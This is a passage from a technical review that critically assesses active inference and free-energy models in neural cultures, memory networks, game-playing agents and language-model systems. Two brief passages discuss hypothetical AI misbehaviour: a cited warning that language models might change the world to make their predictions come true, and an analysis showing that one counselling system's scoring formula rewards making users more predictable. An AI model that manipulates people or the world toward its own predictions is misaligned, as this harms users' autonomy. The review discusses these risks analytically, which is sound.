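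Without any feedback, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* had already reported this kind of learning, and Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, had compared the responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers added a forecast for each culture. They averaged the responses of the two groups of neurons and used the first 10 sessions to estimate the model's thresholds and initial connection strengths. Without using any more recordings, they then calculated how the connections and responses should develop in sessions 11 to 100.

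They report an average error of less than 4 per cent across 30 experiments for the connection strengths up to the last session, and say they could predict more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this the most direct evidence so far that such cultures perform variational inference.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds. It is a squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, so 4 per cent means a typical deviation of 20 per cent. A constant guess can also score well, because the strengths in this measure lie between 0 and 1. If half of them were 0.4 and half 0.6, guessing 0.5 for all of them would give an error of 3.8 per cent. The researchers did find a strong correlation between predicted and estimated strengths, which a constant guess could not produce.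 But the "observed" strengths are estimates, which the researchers obtained by fitting the same model to the responses. The forecast of the responses is therefore the better evidence, and it should be compared with a simpler forecast, such as one that extrapolates the changes over the first 10 sessions.

The drug experiments test the claim that a neuron's threshold encodes the prior. In simulations, the model learned to separate the sources with the correct prior of 0.5, but learned poorly with 0.8 or 0.2. Isomura and colleagues then made cultures more excitable with bicuculline or less excitable with diazepam, and both drugs impaired learning. This result agrees with the model, but many other theories would also predict that neurons learn less well when they are too excitable or not excitable enough.

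Isomura and colleagues raise the objection that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data by construction. They accept that finding a matching generative model proves little, and rely on their forecast as evidence instead. That is the right standard, but the successful forecast supports a specific model of neurons together with the assumption that activity and plasticity lower the same cost. A researcher could have made the same forecast from that cost function without calling it a free energy. The cultures also had no influence over their stimuli, so the experiment did not test how an agent chooses actions.

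### Hopfield networks and the limit on memory

The third construction is a memory network, and here statistical physics and the free energy principle describe the same object. Its ancestor is the Hopfield network of 1982, which has N neurons with states sᵢ of +1 or −1. Each neuron repeatedly adopts the sign of its total input Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ. If the connections are symmetric and the neurons update one at a time, the energy −½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ never rises, so the network settles in a local minimum, or attractor. To store P patterns ξ, one strengthens the connection between neurons that agree and weakens it between those that differ:

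Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ, summed over the patterns.

This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The network usually restores a stored pattern when started from a damaged version of it.

If a network stores too many patterns, they interfere with one another. When a network of N neurons is in one of P stored random patterns, each neuron receives a signal of size 1 towards its correct state, plus noise from the other patterns with variance α = P/N. At α = 0.14, the noise outweighs the signal for about 0.4 per cent of neurons. These neurons flip, which weakens the signal and adds noise for the rest.

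In 1985 Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated where this process ends, using the replica method to average over random patterns. Let m be the overlap between the final state and the stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall. Each neuron then receives a signal m and Gaussian noise with variance αr, where r is the factor by which the other patterns amplify the noise. The overlap must reproduce itself:

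m = erf(y), with y = m/√(2αr),

where erf is the error function. Combined with the equation for r, this gives

erf(y) = y [√(2α) + (2/√π) exp(−y²)].

A solution with good recall exists only up to α ≈ 0.138, where m is still 0.967, so fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons are wrong. Above this value the solution disappears and recall fails abruptly. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 138 random patterns.

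The limit comes more from the Hebbian rule than from the network. Projector networks, which remove the overlap between patterns before storing them, can hold up to N patterns. But calculating their connections requires having all the patterns at once and inverting a matrix.

### A rule that subtracts what the network already predicts

In the network of Spisak and Friston, a neuron's state sᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and has a probability proportional to exp(θᵢsᵢ), where θᵢ = bᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ is its total input and bᵢ its bias. For a belief q about that state, the neuron's local free energy is

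Fᵢ = ψ(θᵢ) − θᵢ⟨sᵢ⟩ − H(q), with ψ(θ) = ln[(2 sinh θ)/θ].

The angle brackets are the average under q, H is the entropy and ψ is the logarithm of the partition function of a single neuron. The best q is again proportional to exp(θᵢsᵢ), with the average

L(θ) = coth θ − 1/θ.

This is the Langevin function, which also describes the average alignment of a small magnet in a field. The neuron can draw a random state from q or take q's average.

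Once the neuron is in a definite state, the part of the free energy that depends on the connections is ψ(θᵢ) − θᵢsᵢ. The slope of ψ is L, so gradient descent gives the learning rule

change in Jᵢⱼ ∝ sᵢsⱼ − L(θᵢ)sⱼ.

The first term is Hebbian, and the second subtracts the correlation that the current connections predict. Suppose neuron i has activity 0.8 and a total input of 1, and neuron j has activity 0.5. The predicted activity of neuron i is L(1) = 0.313, so the connection grows in proportion to (0.8 − 0.313) × 0.5 = 0.24, compared with 0.40 under the Hebbian term alone. If the total input later rises to 5, the prediction is 0.80 and the connection stops growing.

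The subtraction should make attractors overlap less than the patterns they store. If the network has already learned one pattern, it predicts the part of a second pattern that resembles the first, so the connections mainly encode the remainder. For two patterns with a correlation of 0.77, that remainder is 1 − 0.77², or 41 per cent of the second pattern's variance.

### From two patterns to 400 faces

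Spisak and Friston first trained a network of 25 neurons on two 5 × 5 pixel images with a correlation of 0.77. The resulting attractors had a correlation of −0.19 and were not copies of the images, but the network could restore both images from noisy versions by moving at random between attractors and averaging. It also reconstructed a third image that it had not been trained on.

A larger experiment used one 8 × 8 image of each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers ran 380 combinations of two settings, the precision of the neurons (the inverse of the noise temperature) and the strength of the input during training. They then tested how well the network removed noise from the training images and from 1,787 unseen ones. The network recalled the training images best at a precision between 0.1 and 0.5, but it handled unseen images better below 0.1.

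At high precision, the attractors were copies of the ten images. At low precision, only one attractor remained. At intermediate precision, the attractors were nearly orthogonal and some digits shared one, such as 5 and 7 in one example. Spisak and Friston's own grid shows that orthogonality depends on the noise level, which the designer chooses, although they call orthogonal attractors an unavoidable result of minimising free energy.

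When the researchers showed the network the digits 1, 2 and 3 in rapid, fixed order, its connections became asymmetric and it later replayed the sequence unprompted. In another simulation, they left a trained network running without input while it continued to learn, and it kept most of its memories. They present this as resistance to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new. But the network had nothing new to learn, so the result shows only that the memories do not fade by themselves.

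Spisak and Friston also report accurate recall of well over 0.14N patterns, the Hopfield limit, and expect the capacity to approach N. They show this with simulated recall curves and do not repeat the statistical-mechanics calculation for their own rule. The March 2026 version of the paper still marks part of the benchmark as unfinished.

Their most realistic test used 400 photographs of 40 people's faces, at 64 × 64 pixels, in a network with 4,096 neurons. The network recovered the right face from images so noisy that people could barely recognise them. The 400 photographs amount to about 0.10 patterns per neuron, below the Hopfield limit of 0.14, so the test doesn't show that the network can store more patterns than a Hopfield network. It is more informative about how the network handles similar patterns. The Hopfield limit applies to random patterns, and faces closely resemble one another,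 which makes them much harder for the Hebbian rule.

### What follows from Boltzmann machines alone

One can derive the same network without the free energy principle. Start with a Boltzmann machine whose neurons have states between −1 and 1:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ bᵢsᵢ + ½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

With symmetric connections, the probability of one neuron's state given all the others is proportional to exp(θᵢsᵢ), which is the update rule above. Drawing each neuron's state from this distribution in turn is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to simulate a Boltzmann machine. The Bayesian interpretation still applies, since the connections define a prior over patterns, an input acts as evidence by changing the biases, and the network samples from the posterior. Spisak and Friston use this equivalence to explain how the network as a whole performs inference.

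The learning rule also has a familiar source, the pseudo-likelihood. The quantity ψ(θᵢ) − θᵢsᵢ is the negative log probability of one neuron's state given the others, and adding it up over neurons and examples gives the negative log pseudo-likelihood. Statisticians have long used the pseudo-likelihood in place of the true likelihood because it avoids the partition function of the whole network. Spisak and Friston claim that their rule takes less computation than ordinary Boltzmann training, and the saving comes from this substitution, which removes the need for a separate phase in which the network runs freely.

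The memory results can also be obtained without the free-energy principle. D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings*, trained networks of two-valued neurons by maximising pseudo-likelihood. This splits training into separate problems, one for each neuron, which learns to predict its own state from the states of the others. The learning rule is Hebbian early in training. Later, it increases the smallest margin by which any neuron's input points in the correct direction, so the network recovers the stored pattern from a wider range of damaged versions. At a load of 0.4 patterns per neuron, almost three times the Hopfield limit, the training patterns were still attractors that the network could reach from damaged versions.

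The memories formed even though D'Amico and colleagues did not force the connections to be symmetric. With more examples, the network also began to generalise. Its attractors lay as close to unseen examples as to the training ones, in data that included handwritten digits and protein sequences. D'Amico and colleagues explain the effect for random patterns with the statistical mechanics of single neurons, and do not rely on Markov blankets or persistence. Their networks share the features that matter for capacity with those of Spisak and Friston, but differ in having two-valued states and recalling patterns without noise.

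The free-energy principle gave Spisak and Friston a reason to let each neuron minimise its own free energy and to allow asymmetric connections from the start. They argue that the asymmetric part of the connections only makes the network circulate among equally probable states and leaves the states' long-run probabilities almost unchanged. If true, this would extend the theory beyond ordinary Boltzmann machines, but they leave a rigorous proof to future work.

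They propose nearly orthogonal attractors as a signature of the free-energy principle in the brain, and cite a study by Englert and co-authors, including Spisak, which found largely orthogonal attractors in a model fitted to brain scans. A projector network would show the same signature, so the finding does not support the principle over older theories of efficient memory.

### A lattice of recorded neurons

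A designer chooses the couplings of a Hopfield network, while a Boltzmann machine learns them from data. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics but fit the couplings to recordings of neurons. In 2006 Schneidman and co-authors described groups of real neurons by the least structured distribution that reproduces their measured firing rates and pairwise correlations. This distribution is a Boltzmann machine with two-valued neurons. It treats every moment alike, so it ignores how activity develops over time.

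Franchini and Bardella represent time by treating the same neuron at two moments as two different variables. N neurons observed for T time steps form a lattice of N × T sites, each either firing or silent, and an action assigns a probability to every possible recording. They keep only interactions between pairs of sites. For 96 electrodes and 300 time steps, that still leaves about 830 million couplings, far too many to estimate.

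They therefore assume that different neurons interact only within a time step, that each neuron is otherwise influenced only by its own past, and that neither kind of coupling varies across the lattice. The action becomes

S = Σ Iᵢ(t)sᵢ(t) + Σ Aᵢⱼsᵢ(t)sⱼ(t) + Σ B(t,t′)sᵢ(t)sᵢ(t′),

where I represents the input, A couples neurons and B couples times. The number of couplings falls from N²T² to N² + T², or about 99,000 in the example. If B is zero and the input is constant, each time step is an independent draw from the same Boltzmann machine, as in the 2006 model. The Hopfield network is another special case.

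In recordings from monkey premotor cortex, the correlations over time showed a gap just after each spike, when a neuron cannot fire again, and the gap narrowed when overall activity rose. The older model cannot represent this change over time. But Franchini and Bardella acknowledge that these recordings make little use of the theory's treatment of time, and that longer recordings with real memory effects would be a better test.

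They link the fitted distribution to the free energy principle through the bound from Jensen's inequality. This bound holds for any action, including that of a magnet, so it cannot show that the recorded neurons infer anything. Establishing the link would also require showing that the firing patterns encode beliefs about something outside the brain. One way to do this is to vary a hidden cause and test whether the activity follows the posterior probability of that cause, as Isomura and colleagues did with their cultures.

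## Active inference in game-playing agents and language models

The active inference agents described so far keep their beliefs in small tables, with an entry for every combination of state and observation. Such tables are impractical for images, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 × 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values. Researchers have replaced the tables with neural networks, or with models that add and merge parts as data arrive. One agent with a model of the latter type learns simple video games from less experience than two leading reinforcement learning programs, but it usually scores higher without its reward for information. Researchers have also begun to apply expected free energy to language models, mostly to justify rules that can be derived without it.

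### Larger generative models

In deep active inference, neural networks replace the tables. One network turns an image into a belief about the hidden state, a second predicts the image from the state, and a third predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Gradient descent trains all three to lower variational free energy. There are too many plans to score them all, so the agent samples some of them or trains another network to propose actions. Expected information about the weights is also hard to calculate. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* estimated it by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions disagreed.

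Active inference differs from model-based reinforcement learning in how the agent scores its plans. Both can use such a generative model. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program, trains its model of the world on a weighted version of the same bound and then uses the model to maximise reward.

*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) proposes building large models from two standard parts, without neural networks. A hidden Markov model describes jumps between discrete states, and a switching linear dynamical system describes continuous motion that follows one of several linear rules at a time. Deciding how to connect the parts is difficult because ten variables already allow more than 10¹² causal diagrams. Da Costa and colleagues fix most of the structure in advance and search over only four kinds of depth, such as the number of levels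 and the number of factors that vary independently. They still describe learning structure and parameters together, at scale, as the main unsolved problem.

### Renormalising generative models

*From pixels to planning* (Friston et al., 2024) proposed the renormalising generative model, a hierarchical model of this discrete kind. It divides an image into small blocks and gives each block a state. It then groups neighbouring blocks, gives each combination of states that occurs in the data a state at the next level, and repeats this grouping until one state represents the whole image. With groups of 2 × 2, a grid of 32 × 32 blocks needs five steps. Higher levels also cover longer stretches of time. Da Costa and colleagues cite video clips and jazz generated by the model as evidence of what it can express, but say that the method for growing it is "currently limited in scale".

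Like renormalisation in physics, the model groups neighbours into blocks and uses the same form of description at every level. But it learns separate tables from data at each level instead of tracking how one set of parameters changes from scale to scale. The lower tables keep the fine detail so that the model can reproduce it. Building the hierarchy does not identify a fixed point or show which details are safe to ignore.

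The grouping also relies on nearby pixels belonging together. Four neighbouring blocks with ten states each could form 10,000 combinations, and the model stays small only if few of these occur. This is reasonable for simple images and repetitive games, but it does not solve the problem of finding the right neighbours in text.

### How AXIOM models a game

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, present an agent that represents a game as a set of moving objects. Most of the team work at VERSES, a company that develops active inference software. AXIOM's model has four parts, each of which is a mixture, meaning that it explains every data point by one of several components:

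| Part | What each component represents | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|
| Slot model | one object, with its position, colour and size | 32 |
| Identity model | one type of object | 32 |
| Transition model | one linear pattern of motion, such as falling | 500 |
| Recurrent model | one kind of situation, with its usual next motion and reward | 5,000 |

The slot model assigns each pixel to an object. The recurrent model then uses each object's type and position, the nearest other object and the action to predict the reward and the object's next pattern of motion. All objects share the same patterns of motion, so what the agent learns from one falling object also applies to other falling objects.

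The model grows as the agent plays. A component keeps a new data point y if its expected log probability for y is at least ln p₀(y) + ln α, where p₀ is the prediction of an empty component and α sets how readily the model grows. If no component reaches this threshold, the model adds a new one. Every 500 frames, the program tries to merge up to 2,000 pairs of situations. It accepts a merge if the simpler model explains rewards and motions simulated from the current model at least as well. For example, if the player has lost a point at several places along the bottom of the screen, merging these events can produce a rule for the whole edge. AXIOM learns from each frame once, without using gradient descent or storing old frames for later training.

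To plan, AXIOM samples 512 sequences of 32 actions and simulates each of them three times. The score of a sequence is

Σ 0.99ᵗ × (predicted reward + 0.1 × expected information gain),

where the information concerns the recurrent model. AXIOM carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again, drawing many of the new sequences from actions that scored well before. The factor of 0.1 is a setting, the same for all games. In the standard formula for expected free energy, a nat of information counts as much as a nat of log preference. Here ten nats are worth one point in the game, so the experiments don't test the standard exchange rate between information and preference.

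### Scores with and without the information term

Heins and colleagues built ten games for the comparison, most of them simplified versions of arcade classics, with single-coloured shapes as objects. The player gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game to learn from the screen, starting from nothing. The baselines were DreamerV3 and BBF, a program that learns the value of actions without modelling the game. The table gives the total reward over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs:

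| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

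AXIOM did far better than both baselines in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions, but worse than both in Cross and Drive. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that AXIOM matches or beats them in every game. The baselines were also still learning, and with 100,000 steps BBF reached about the same score in Hunt as AXIOM had with 10,000. In Gold, both baselines levelled off below AXIOM.

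The last column tests expected free energy most directly. Without the information term, AXIOM averaged higher in eight of the ten games, and its mean over all games rose from 71 to 85. Judging by the spread between runs, the improvement is clear in Cross and Drive and less certain elsewhere. The term seems to have helped only in Bounce, a version of Pong.

Heins and colleagues explain that collisions are informative at first, so an agent that values information keeps colliding. In Cross, the player must cross eight lanes of traffic. The version without the information term stopped trying after its first few collisions, which is why it lost only 7 points. Giving up early produces a good score over 10,000 steps but is a poor way to learn the game, so total reward understates what exploration could achieve over a longer period. Heins and colleagues expect the information term to matter more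 in games that are hard to explore, which these games were not designed to be.

Merging situations made a larger difference. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM also did better in nine games when the researchers simplified how it represents the distance between objects and adjusted how close two objects must be to interact in each game. These results suggest that AXIOM learns quickly because its model suits games made of simple moving objects. The version without the information term keeps the advantage, though it is in effect a reinforcement learning agent that plans with a Bayesian model. This ablation contradicts Da Costa and colleagues, who credit AXIOM's efficient learning to actions that maximise information gain.

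AXIOM is also small, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. AXIOM and BBF each train in about half an hour on one graphics processor, while DreamerV3 takes 2.5 hours. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AXIOM's assumptions about objects by hand, and think it would need to learn such assumptions to play games like Minecraft or those on the Atari console.

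### A test from outside the company

*JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Glasgow, tests a different active inference agent on a game in which a bat has to catch a falling ball. Position and speed vary continuously, and the agent knows the laws of motion, but its observations of the ball are noisy. It keeps a Gaussian belief about the state and prefers to observe a collision between bat and ball. At each step it typically simulates 300 random plans of 100 steps and carries out the first action of the best one. The baseline keeps the same kind of belief but uses only its mean to calculate where the ball will land, then moves the bat there.

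Kaul and colleagues report that the baseline caught fewer balls as the noise increased and the trajectories became harder, while the active inference agent's performance declined less if it planned far enough ahead. But the main experiments omit the information term, because the agent already knows how the ball moves, so they show the benefit of planning with the whole belief instead of its average. A reinforcement learning planner could also plan with the whole belief, but the study did not include one.

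The information term appears in a separate demonstration, in which unknown friction slows the bat. The agent's estimate of the friction started at 0.25 and rose towards the true value of 0.35. Kaul and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent seeks information. But any agent that moves the bat and updates its belief would also learn about the friction, so the demonstration needs a comparison with an agent that lacks the information term.

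A third agent received the game as images, which a small neural network converted into positions. With clean images of 32 × 32 pixels, the agent caught 90 per cent of balls that fell straight down and 67 per cent of those that fell at an angle. When random black and white dots replaced 5 per cent of the pixels, these figures dropped to 39 and 12 per cent. In the network's training images, such dots had replaced at most 0.5 per cent of the pixels. Planning also requires a lot of computation, with about 4.5 million evaluations of the model for one trial of 150 steps.

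Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the 2020 critique of expected free energy, wrote a retrospective on the field in 2024. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) summarises his view as being that active inference differs from control as inference mainly in how it represents goals, although its objective puts more emphasis on information and exploration. The AXIOM results fit this assessment, because they demonstrate a good generative model and the one part specific to active inference contributed little.

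### Do language models act and perceive?

In 2023, Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov argued that language models are atypical active inference agents. A language model has a generative model of text and learns by reducing its surprise at the next token. Its outputs also change the world, because people read them and some end up in the training data of later models. They argued that it lacked a tight loop from its actions back to its perception. They expected this loop to close soon, and warned that a model might then reduce its prediction errors by changing the world to fit its predictions.

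The first half of this forecast has come true for agents with tools. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message a few seconds later and revises the program. Its next prediction depends on the results of its own action, which is the loop Kulveit and co-authors described. The agent's weights usually stay fixed during the task, so whatever it learns from the result is in the text in its context window.

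The loop alone does not create a drive to make predictions come true. In pretraining, the text exists before the model predicts it, so the model's outputs cannot make it easier to predict. Later training on tasks rewards actions for results such as a program that passes its tests, whether or not the model expected those results. Such training can produce agents that look things up before acting, but any reward maximiser does this when the information is useful. Only an agent that gave up reward to get useless information would point to active inference in particular.

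### Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty

The penalised fine-tuning behind Song and Zhu's account of detailed balance is exactly a form of variational inference. Let q(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a prompt, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The new model p should maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y)R(y) − β KL(p‖q).

Define p*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into J gives

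J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*. The best model is therefore the original one, reweighted by exp(R/β).

Suppose that the original model gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that their rewards are 0 and 1, and that β is 0.5. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Moving further towards the rewarded answer would cost more in divergence than it gains in reward:

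| Model | Probability of the rewarded answer | Divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reweighted | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Always gives the rewarded answer | 1 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

Dividing J by −β gives a variational free energy, Σ p ln[p/(q exp(R/β))]. The answer takes the place of the hidden state, the original model is the prior, and exp(R/β) acts as the likelihood of an imagined observation that the answer is good. Fine-tuning then approximates the posterior over answers given that observation.

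This is not yet active inference. The inference concerns the model's own output, so it involves no belief about a hidden state of the world. The observation is also imagined and fixed in advance, so the model cannot learn anything from it, and the objective has no term for expected information.

The objective avoids the excessive optimism that control as inference can produce, if R is the average reward. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with an average reward of 0.5, conditioning on success made the agent gamble 85 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and an original model indifferent between the two, fine-tuning on the average reward makes the model gamble 38 per cent of the time.

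### Deciding which question to ask

Dutta and colleagues apply expected free energy to assistants that lack information about a task. The assistant can ask the user, search for a document or call a tool, and each of these takes time or tokens. It keeps a belief about the missing facts and predicts how each possible answer would change that belief. It acts on the task once no further question is worth the time or tokens.

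Seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play a version of Twenty Questions. A program picks an item from a table of 25 to 300, and the model asks about one attribute at a time. Every answer is correct, so the remaining uncertainty is exactly the logarithm of the number of items left. Correct answers also make it possible to calculate the best strategy and count how many extra questions a model needs. With 100 items, a yes-or-no question provides 1 bit of information if the answer is yes for 50 of them, but only 0.47 bits on average if it is yes for 10.

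Dutta and colleagues show that if the answers are certain given the item and the agent has no preference between them, minimising expected free energy means choosing the question with the largest expected information gain. An ordinary information bonus gives the same rule, so it would work equally well here. They present active inference as a convenient language for design and don't claim it is a rival to reinforcement learning. They also note that always choosing the most informative next question is not the best strategy over a whole dialogue.

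Choosing questions by information gain can also lead an agent to ask the wrong one. Suppose an assistant has to write a program and doesn't know which of two programming languages the user wants or which of eight cities the user lives in. Asking about the city provides 3 bits and asking about the language provides 1 bit, but only the language matters. A designer can leave the city out of the hidden state, but must then decide beforehand what is relevant. Dutta and colleagues solve the problem with a second rule, under which the assistant asks only if the answer is expected to reduce the loss from the final decision by more than the penalty for asking. This is the standard value-of-information rule from decision theory, and it doesn't need expected free energy.

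### Modelling the person in the conversation

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, use a similar score in PUMA, a dialogue system for health counselling. A user who reports taking a new medicine for two weeks may be worried about side effects, confident or about to give up. PUMA keeps a belief about this hidden state and a model of how each kind of reply would change it. It chooses the reply with the lowest value of

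expected uncertainty about the user's next state − expected log preference for the user's response.

Luo and colleagues report better outcomes over long conversations than strong language-model systems, and more reliable estimates of the user's state. These results do not show that expected free energy is responsible, since an explicit model of the user could help under any rule for choosing replies. Testing this would require keeping the user model and replacing expected free energy with expected reward, with and without a standard information bonus.

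PUMA's formula scores a reply by the uncertainty that remains after the user responds, whereas an information bonus would score it by the information that the response provides. The two can favour different replies when a reply changes the user's state. Suppose that an open question leaves the user in one of two equally likely states, and that the response identifies the state with 90 per cent certainty. The response provides 0.368 nats of information and leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty. A reassuring statement might instead put 95 per cent of users in one state and produce a response that provides no information, but leave only 0.199 nats of uncertainty. If the preferences are equal, PUMA's rule selects the statement and an information bonus selects the question.

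The formula thus rewards making a person more predictable. This is a small version of what Kulveit and co-authors warned about, although it follows from the formula and Luo and colleagues did not observe it. A designer can avoid it by subtracting the uncertainty expected before the response, as the usual definition of expected free energy does.

### Rewards from agreement and rarity

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, use the free energy principle to design a reward for training a language model without correct answers. An existing method, TTRL, has the model answer each question several times and rewards the most common answer, even when it is wrong. The new method, FREIA, also rewards rare answers, especially when the model's answers are inconsistent.

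FREIA samples eight answers to each question. It raises the share of each distinct answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives weights w. Confidence C is 1 if all answers agree and falls to 0 if the weights are equal. The reward is

R = C × (1 for the most common answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − C) × tanh(−ln w).

If one answer occurs five times, another twice and a third once, the rewards are as follows:

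| Number of times given | Reward at α = 1 | Reward at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

At α = 1 the rarest answer receives the highest reward, and at α = 2 the majority answer does, so α determines what the model learns from such a question. A second mechanism weakens the learning signal from high rewards when only a few answers receive them. In the example with α = 1, it multiplies the signals from the two rarer answers by 0.34 and those from the majority answer by 0.66.

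On six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.2 per cent before training, 38.1 with TTRL, 38.5 with FREIA and 38.3 when trained on the correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 30.1 with FREIA and 29.5 with TTRL. That lead depends on two competitions of 30 problems each, in which FREIA scored 10.0 per cent and TTRL 6.7, a difference of one problem per competition. On the four larger or easier sets together, TTRL was slightly ahead.

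FREIA's reward is a majority vote plus a bonus for rare answers, weighted by confidence. It has little to do with the free energy principle, since it contains no generative model of the problem and no bound on surprise, and its "belief" about the correct answer is the share of votes. To show that the exact form matters, Huang and colleagues would need to compare its bonus with simpler ones of the same strength, such as one proportional to −ln w, on enough problems to detect a difference of half a percentage point.
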